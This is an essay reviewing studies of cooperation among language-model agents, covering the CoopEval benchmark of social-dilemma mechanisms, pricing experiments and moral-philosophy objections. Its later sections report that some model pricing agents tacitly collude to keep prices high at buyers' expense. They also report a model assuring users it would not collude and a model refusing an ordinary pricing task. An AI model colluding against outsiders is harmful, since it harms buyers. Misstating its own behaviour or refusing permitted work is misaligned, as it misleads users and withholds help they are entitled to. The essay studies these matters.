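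In all the proofs, players do their part in the better outcome and fall back on the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. Under repetition and reputation, they fall back in later rounds. A mediator's rule includes the fallback for players who delegate when others don't. With a contract, whether players fall back is settled before the game starts, because all of them defect if anyone refuses to sign.

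The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach the better outcome, because universal defection is still an equilibrium. If Rose won't sign, Bill's signature has no effect, and if she always defects, he can do no better than defect too. Gauthier's choice of dispositions also produced a second equilibrium that players might not reach.

A compulsory fine would remove the bad equilibrium, since Bill would have to pay whether or not he had agreed to the rule. The bad equilibrium remains under the four mechanisms because they are voluntary. Tewolde and colleagues mention that some forms of contract can also rule out inefficient outcomes but tend to divide the gains unequally.

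### Six models told to be selfish

CoopEval tests whether language models find the better equilibrium. It uses four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone;
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5;
- the trust game, with both players choosing at the same time;
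- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers who name the same price each earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but one who drops to 4 earns 6. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut at 4 and at 3, so careful reasoners end up at 2.

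The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the prompts, the researchers gave the moves neutral names and told each model to maximize its own points. In the repeated games, there was an 80% chance of another round, and players saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a design, and the players voted on which one to use. The researchers ran every possible match-up three times, except in the reputation games, where partners kept changing. They collected more than 50,000 decisions.

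They measured performance by a model's average payoff across all match-ups, by its payoff after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, and by deviation ratings, which rank models by how little a user would regret switching to them. Only the average payoff is available for reputation.

The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

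| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
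| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually kept its money. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that blamed free riding on reasoning models. But their prompts asked for as many points as possible in a single round, and defecting is the correct response. The baseline therefore shows that the models follow a selfish instruction well, but it is little evidence of what they would do without one.

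It does make the rest of the experiment easy to interpret. The same models, with the same selfish goal, cooperated far more once the rules changed, so the new rules must have caused the difference.

### What selection removed

Scores were near 1 after selection because the models' shares of the population changed, while each model's behaviour stayed the same. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while Claude and both Gemini models averaged about 0.86. As GPT-4o and other weak players disappeared from the population, the remaining models met more partners that used the mediator effectively. GPT-4o also had the worst average deviation rating in all four conditions where the researchers computed one, and the Gemini models did best overall.

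Without a mechanism, selection worked the other way. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others drove it out.

Selection doesn't always favour cooperation, even when the rules allow it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a repeated donor game over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that some of these changes came from the way models rewrite strategies rather than from selection.

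### Why reputation did so badly

Fuller records made the models less cooperative. By the theorem they should have helped, because they show whether a past defection was a justified punishment. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with players' own records, the average payoff fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer expected game gives a selfish player more reason to protect its reputation.

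Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives and a mediator reduces the problem to one choice, whereas players have to interpret a record and had no agreed norm for doing so. Risk may also matter, because a player can delegate to a well-designed mediator without fear of exploitation, while in a repeated game somebody has to cooperate first. In the opening round of the reputation games, every model except the Gemini models defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

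The results from the stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check, fit this explanation. Players in that game have no temptation to exploit a cooperator, and the models earned 4.96 out of a possible 5 under the reputation mechanism. Contracts did worst of the mechanisms there because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled them poorly.

Tewolde warns that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism, and another version of reputation may well do better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language models share public gossip about each other. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read the messages before they act. It also cites work showing that well-known reputation rules can become unstable when players have private, noisy or incomplete information.

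### The reasons the models gave

The researchers had GPT-5.2, one of the tested models, search the written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The models justified most decisions at least partly by their own payoff or by equilibrium play. Without a mechanism, they almost never mentioned trust or the common good. Under repetition and reputation, they often wrote about trust and about influencing what others would do later. Reciprocity came up occasionally under repetition, mostly from Claude and Gemini, but never under reputation. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions. Fairness between players hardly came up under any mechanism.

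These models' stated reasons for cooperating were those of Gauthier's straightforward maximizers. Their moves fit these reasons, because they stopped cooperating when it no longer raised their payoffs.

GPT-4o is an exception. In some games it worked out that one move was better whatever the other players did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation in the baseline may therefore come more from confused reasoning than from kindness.

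### When the agents have to write the rules

The high score for contracts depends on good proposals. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50–67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it.

Contracts did much worse in a simulated market without that vote. In Ng and Shen (2026), *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 selfish agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. The agents could always talk. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added up to 16 programs that cheated in every trade.

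| Rules added to free communication | Total payoff of an average honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Agents may drop and add trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court that charges for complaints | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Agents had to negotiate every contract separately and often refused or broke them, so they made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Punishment came last because each agent left the burden of punishing to the others. Selfish learners that lost points by punishing defectors failed for the same reason. Ng and Shen ran each version only once and with one model, so the exact order may not hold. Their market without added rules also still had a mechanism, since the agents remembered their partners and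 met them again, which may be why trade never collapsed.

The effect of a contract also depends on whether it is written in code or ordinary language. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, paying with chips that they sometimes had to get from each other. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% when software turned the agreement into code and enforced it, and 46% when the agreement stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, but players with ordinary-language contracts were more likely to think they had done enough and stop trading.

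### Rules or character

Tewolde and colleagues argue against relying on moral training or instructions because every developer or user has to be willing to adopt them, and because selection removes the agents that have them in an unmodified social dilemma. The second argument is sound for an agent that cooperates with everyone, since in a single prisoner's dilemma it always earns less than a defector would. CoopEval doesn't test this argument on moral agents, because the only model that selection removed for cooperating was GPT-4o, which had received the same selfish instructions as the other models.

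Agents that cooperate selectively are harder to classify, because their success depends on the rules as well as on their own design. Danielson's robots beat defectors in single-round games, but only because they could read each other's code. Making code visible is also a change to the rules, and Tewolde and colleagues list games with visible code among the mechanisms that remain to be tested. Gauthier's constrained maximizers likewise benefit from their disposition to cooperate only when the game lets them recognize each other.

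These rule changes work only under certain conditions. Reputation needs reliable records, and a mediator or a contract needs someone to carry out its terms. Payments are useless where one player's loss can't become the other's gain, as when Bill's cap has only sentimental value. Contracts can also be laborious to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract over joint actions may have to cover every combination of moves in every situation.

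No contract can cover every situation. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant contingencies, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. This doesn't contradict the CoopEval theorem, which assumes that a contract can refer to every move in the game. Suppose Bill and Rose's contract says only that each must hand over a cap. Bill can hand over a moth-eaten one, and no fine for keeping his cap will stop him. An agent that gave weight to Rose's payoff might hand over a good cap anyway. Huang and colleagues propose such prosocial agents as the remedy, although this again requires developers who are willing to build them.

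Enforceable contracts are a small version of Hobbes's answer to the Fool, since Bill keeps his word because somebody will penalize him if he doesn't. But the players have to trust the enforcer. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that in a simulated town of AI agents, a central enforcer prevented crime only while the organization running it was honest. Gauthier hoped to do without an enforcer by having agents constrain themselves, which would be most valuable where nobody can supervise them or the supervisor is corrupt.

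The two answers could also support each other. Rules can protect moral agents from the severe exploitation they faced in the learning simulations, and moral agents can behave well in situations the rules don't cover. Ng and Shen suggest combining mediation with prosocial instructions but have not tried it. A useful experiment would enter morally trained models in CoopEval alongside selfish ones, then add a loophole to the contracts. It would show whether the moral models can compete with the selfish ones under good rules, and whether they still cooperate when they find the loophole.

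## Whether cooperative behaviour amounts to morality

Contracts and mediators get selfish agents to cooperate without making them any more moral, and their proponents don't claim otherwise. Danielson and the designers of moral rewards try to make the agents themselves moral. Their agents give up a gain of their own to benefit the group, which looks like something people morally ought to do. Whether this sacrifice is in fact moral depends partly on things the payoff matrix leaves out.

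### Cooperation at other people's expense

Sellers in a market face a social dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. A seller that keeps its price high is therefore cooperating in the same sense as a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, but buyers pay more as a result. So an agent can cooperate and still wrong somebody, and evidence that it cooperates doesn't show that it acts morally. Tucker's two prisoners are another example, because if they are guilty, they cooperate by hiding a crime from the prosecutor.

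*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion", which usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. Language models can produce similar results without being instructed to. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Lee had models set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods. Each product cost 1 to make, and buyers could switch firms or buy nothing. The models could not communicate, and Lee prompted them to seek the highest long-run profit without mentioning coordination. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning off or at the minimum setting.

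If each of the four firms charges the best price given what the others charge, the price is 1.33 and each firm earns 0.08 per period. A monopolist who owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. But if one firm drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

The table shows averages over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. Extra profit is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level, and the scale for buyers' benefit is reversed.

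| Who sets the prices | Average price | Extra profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four copies of DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four copies of GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| One copy of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

GPT-5 nano's profit was low because its prices drifted so high that many buyers left, not because of competition. Claude and Gemini mostly settled on a high price and kept it. A form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" appeared in 53% of Gemini's notes to itself and 46% of Claude's. Four of the all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the models described even this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

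The problem persists with better reasoning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later added a test of GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Two rival sellers charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that whether prices stay high also depends on how firms deploy the models. Agents that set a price every period after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high when competing with each other, but agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing at intervals moved towards competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others.

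A defender of cooperation can reply that these studies draw the group too narrowly. If the buyers count as members, charging them a high price is defection. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns the four firms a combined 0.48 more per period and costs the buyers 0.66. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) applies a similar idea when it classifies messages between AI shopkeepers. It counts an offer to pool orders from a large supplier as ordinary cooperation, but an invitation to coordinate retail prices as collusion.

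This reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting the objection. Someone has to decide who belongs to the group before a cooperative move can count in an agent's favour, and the game doesn't determine who belongs.

### Those who have nothing to offer in return

Buyers can at least bargain, because sellers need their money. Others have no such leverage, which creates a problem for any theory that bases morality on mutual advantage, as Gauthier's does:

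1. On such a theory, agents have reason to accept moral constraints because each gains when all accept them.
2. Many animals and some very weak people can suffer harm but cannot offer anything in return.
3. Stronger agents therefore gain nothing by accepting constraints towards them.
4. So the theory gives stronger agents no reason to treat them well.

Most people believe that we owe something to animals and to the very weak. If so, mutual advantage can't be the whole of morality.

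A change to the cap game shows which designs have this problem. Suppose Rose has no cap, and Bill has one that is worth 1 to him and would be worth 3 to her. A constrained maximizer in Bill's place keeps the cap, because no joint plan would benefit both of them. A program that returns cooperation has none to return, because Rose has no cap to give. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives its cap only if it thinks Rose may be of its own type.

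*Homo moralis*, which considers what it would earn if the other player did the same, gives only in some circumstances. If a coin toss decides which of the two has the cap, each would earn 1.5 points on average if both followed a rule of giving it away, and 0.5 if both followed a rule of keeping it. An agent that puts more than a third of its weight on this moral consideration would therefore give. But if Bill always has the cap, Rose cannot do the same as him, so he loses 1 point by giving, however much weight he puts on the moral consideration.

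According to *Artificial Morality*, experiments and simulations commonly make reciprocity and fairness seem more important and altruism less important. The choice of games may partly explain this. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma can return a favour, so the game cannot show what altruism does for those who can't.

One reply is that people who can bargain often care about those who can't, and can insist on protecting them as part of the deal. But those who can't bargain are left unprotected when nobody strong enough cares about them. A better reply is that designers don't have to limit an agent's concern to possible partners. Okamoto (2023) argues in *Clockwork Courage* that a robot's virtues should serve the well-being of those its actions affect. An agent that maximizes the sum of payoffs would also hand over the cap, provided its designer included Rose's payoff in the sum.

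The objection therefore shows that mutual advantage is not a complete account of morality, though keeping mutually beneficial agreements may still be one part of it. A conditional cooperator would need a separate rule for those who cannot reciprocate, and a way to distinguish them from those who refuse.

### Moral theories reduced to a formula

Philosophers may also object that the moral agents in these experiments are caricatures. We can learn about a moral theory from an experiment only if the agent has the features that define the theory, and several of the agents lack them.

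One example is the agent that loses 5 points for defecting on a cooperator. If its reward also includes its own payoff, it will break the rule whenever exploitation brings more than 5 extra points. Someone who takes a duty strictly would not consider that option. Leaving the payoff out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations with partner choice, agents with no payoff in their reward preferred partners who defected, apparently because this lowered their risk of incurring the penalty.

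The utilitarian agent counts only the players' payoffs, but utilitarians count everyone an action affects. In Lee's market, a firm that maximized the four firms' total profit would choose the monopoly price, while a firm that also counted the buyers would prefer the competitive price to the monopoly price.

*Homo moralis* captures only part of Kant's test. Kant asks whether people could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle, not how much they would earn if everyone did. He also forbids treating others merely as a means, yet in one game from the fine-tuning study, an agent following the *Homo moralis* formula would exploit a partner who moved first and cooperated.

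The usual defence of a simple model is that it isolates one feature. *Artificial Morality* describes simple agents in simple games as proofs of concept, meant to show that designers can program moral behaviour at all. It also separates moral engineering from moral science. An effective moral program might reveal little about human ethics, just as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played excellent chess without explaining how people play. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) treat the values themselves as interchangeable because they are studying how to combine an explicit principle with learning.

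Some of the distortion comes from reinforcement learning. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that moral theories usually share no common scale, so the behaviour of an agent that combines them depends on how its designer scales each one. They suggest first filtering out all forbidden actions, then letting the agent choose among the rest by character or by consequences. This would make a duty strict again. But the filter is a set of fixed rules, and they criticize such rules elsewhere for failing in unclear situations. They have not tested the design.

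The objection that these agents are caricatures counts more against their labels than against the experiments. A model can legitimately isolate one feature if the omitted ones would not change the conclusion. The simulations show that a particular penalty leaves an agent open to exploitation, which is equally useful to know whether or not the agent is called deontological. They are not evidence that people with a sense of duty are easy to exploit.

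### Right action without the right motive

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant finds no moral worth in his action. One can make the same argument about machines. Moral action requires doing the right thing because it is right, or at least understanding why it is right. A program only conforms to whatever its designer wrote or rewarded, so even its best behaviour isn't moral.

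*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts part of this. It concludes that current language models do not have moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

On Danielson's functional view, an agent becomes moral when it limits its own actions for the sake of benefits it shares with others. This definition doesn't require consciousness or feelings, so a program with a few lines of Prolog can satisfy it. Taken literally, it would also cover a seller that forgoes a profitable price cut out of loyalty to a cartel, so it needs a further condition about harm to outsiders.

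Okamoto defends a similar view of virtue. For Aristotle, virtues are traits that people need in order to live well, and critics object that a robot has no life of its own to live well. A hammer that drives nails perfectly is an excellent hammer, but nobody calls it ethical. Okamoto replies that, unlike a hammer, a robot working among people has the job, in part, of treating them well, so being excellent at its job can include behaving in ethically desirable ways. Okamoto calls the traits behind such behaviour "virtual virtues". Like human virtues, they guide conduct across many situations, but they aim at people's well-being instead of the robot's own happiness.

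The philosopher Ryan Tonkens imagines a robotic clown that has real virtues and considerable autonomy but is not allowed to quit its job. He worries that keeping the clown would resemble slavery if it were virtuous in the human sense. Okamoto answers that the comparison fails for a machine whose virtues do not serve any happiness of its own.

Okamoto also observes that moral theories mainly serve to justify actions and don't describe how people think. Even a committed utilitarian doesn't calculate consequences before every act. So the absence of explicit moral reasoning cannot by itself disqualify a machine from being moral. Okamoto takes a definition that fits machines from the philosopher Julia Driver, who describes a virtue as a trait that systematically produces good under normal circumstances.

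This is a good answer for a designer deciding what to build. People who depend on an agent to keep its agreements have little reason to care whether it deserves praise. But motives still matter on the functional view, because they also determine when good behaviour will stop. Kant's shopkeeper may well overcharge a customer who cannot find out and will never return. Similarly, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last.

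For a machine, the practical counterpart of a motive is whatever its cooperation depends on. This matters under Driver's definition, which requires good results across normal circumstances. Okamoto is therefore too lenient in suggesting that it may be enough for human evaluators to accept that an AI appears virtuous, because an agent can appear virtuous in every situation they check and still fail in other normal circumstances.

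### When the gain belongs to someone else

An agent that cooperates at a loss often gives up something that belongs to its user, or principal, whereas a person who does so gives up something of their own. If Bill sends a program to play a single round of the cap game and it cooperates, he ends up with one point fewer than if it had defected, whatever Rose does. The objection is that a morally generous agent wrongs its principal, because an agent should look after its principal's interests and nobody may give away another person's property without authority.

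The best reply starts from what the principal is entitled to. If Bill has promised Rose his cap, he still owes it to her when he sends a program to act for him, so a program that keeps his promise takes nothing he had a right to keep. A principal also has no right to gains from wronging outsiders, so a pricing agent that refuses to collude doesn't cheat its owner.

Such refusals can go too far. When Fish and colleagues tested models on setting prices for a seller with no competitors, Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs. In one refusal, it wrote that it was not comfortable recommending prices that could take advantage of consumers. This deprived the user of help with an ordinary business task, but because the model refused openly, the user could look for help elsewhere. An agent that quietly charged less than its user wanted would have denied the user that choice.

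This reply doesn't cover pure generosity. If nobody has promised anything and defecting would wrong no one, a program that makes Bill poorer for a stranger's benefit needs his permission. It may be possible to justify the policy to him in advance, because where others can inspect its code, a program that keeps agreements earns more on average than one that doesn't. That gives Bill a selfish reason to choose it, but only where cooperation earns him more overall. Only his own wish to be generous could justify an agent that cooperates with everyone, including known defectors.

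It is harder to say who should choose the agent's values. Tennant and colleagues leave this question outside the scope of their paper, but note that users could specify the values. Letting users choose respects them but not the people the agent deals with, since a seller could choose loyalty to other sellers. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that cooperation needs legitimacy, because an arrangement works only while its participants keep accepting it. That gives a designer reason to consult the participants, but their acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement is just, since the members of a cartel may accept theirs too.

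Users may also not know what they have chosen. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not. Merchants could believe such an answer in good faith while their agents kept prices high. Their ignorance may not excuse them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance program if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. An agent's designer therefore owes the principal an accurate account of when the agent will give up a gain, and for whom.

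### Telling moral constraint from habit, imitation and calculation

An agent may cooperate because of a moral constraint or habit, because it imitates texts about similar situations, or because it calculates that cooperating will benefit it. Any of these can produce a cooperation rate of 100%. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). Tests that measure only the answers face a "facsimile problem", because a model can reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitment.

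Changing the game can separate some of these explanations. The table shows what to expect from an agent that cooperated in the original version.

| Change to the game | Moral constraint | Habit | Calculation of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting pays more and nobody can respond | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Cooperating seriously harms an outsider | stops | cooperates | cooperates if it still pays |
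| The partner can never repay | depends on the principle | cooperates | defects |
| The partner releases the agent from a promise | may stop | cooperates | no change |
| Helping costs nothing and earns nothing | helps | helps | has no reason either way |

To detect imitation, a tester can keep the payoffs and change the names or the story. The new details must be morally irrelevant, because even a principled agent should respond to a morally relevant change, such as the addition of a signed contract.

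Tests of cooperation can usefully start with help that takes nothing from the helper, before moving to help that requires a sacrifice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed pieces of information that others could send without losing anything. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance while others stayed below 20%, and more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A model that withholds information in this setting cannot be doing so to avoid a loss to itself.

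Testers can also replace the partner, but they have to check how behaviour changes as well as whether it does. A pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026) took three markets in which two copies of GPT-6-Luna had settled on high prices and continued each from the same saved point. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods with the same sellers, in 9 of 30 after a fresh agent replaced one seller, and in 1 of 30 after fresh agents replaced both. The newcomers had opened with prices above the monopoly level, so the lower counts do not necessarily mean that competition returned.

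Varying the justification is harder. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, cites a finding by Snoswell and colleagues that tests of models' justifications do not check whether the reasoning supports the decision. Fish and colleagues' method could help. They rewound their pricing experiments to an early period, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent then charged substantially more. A tester could likewise delete a moral reason from an agent's notes and see whether the agent still cooperates.

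The agent should also have to notice the reason without being told it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize tests that highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. The researchers also score whether a model identifies those facts, weighs them and recognizes when it needs more information. Lee's prompt mentioned demand but not the people who would pay the higher prices, so the results don't show whether the models would knowingly harm buyers. One version of the test could state the buyers' losses and another could leave the model to work them out.

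These comparisons require separate scores for each version of a game. Suppose Carol loses 5 points whenever Bill and Rose exchange caps, more than the 4 points they gain between them. An agent that cooperates whether or not Carol is in the game has an overall cooperation rate of 100%. An agent that stops cooperating when doing so would hurt her has a rate of 50%.
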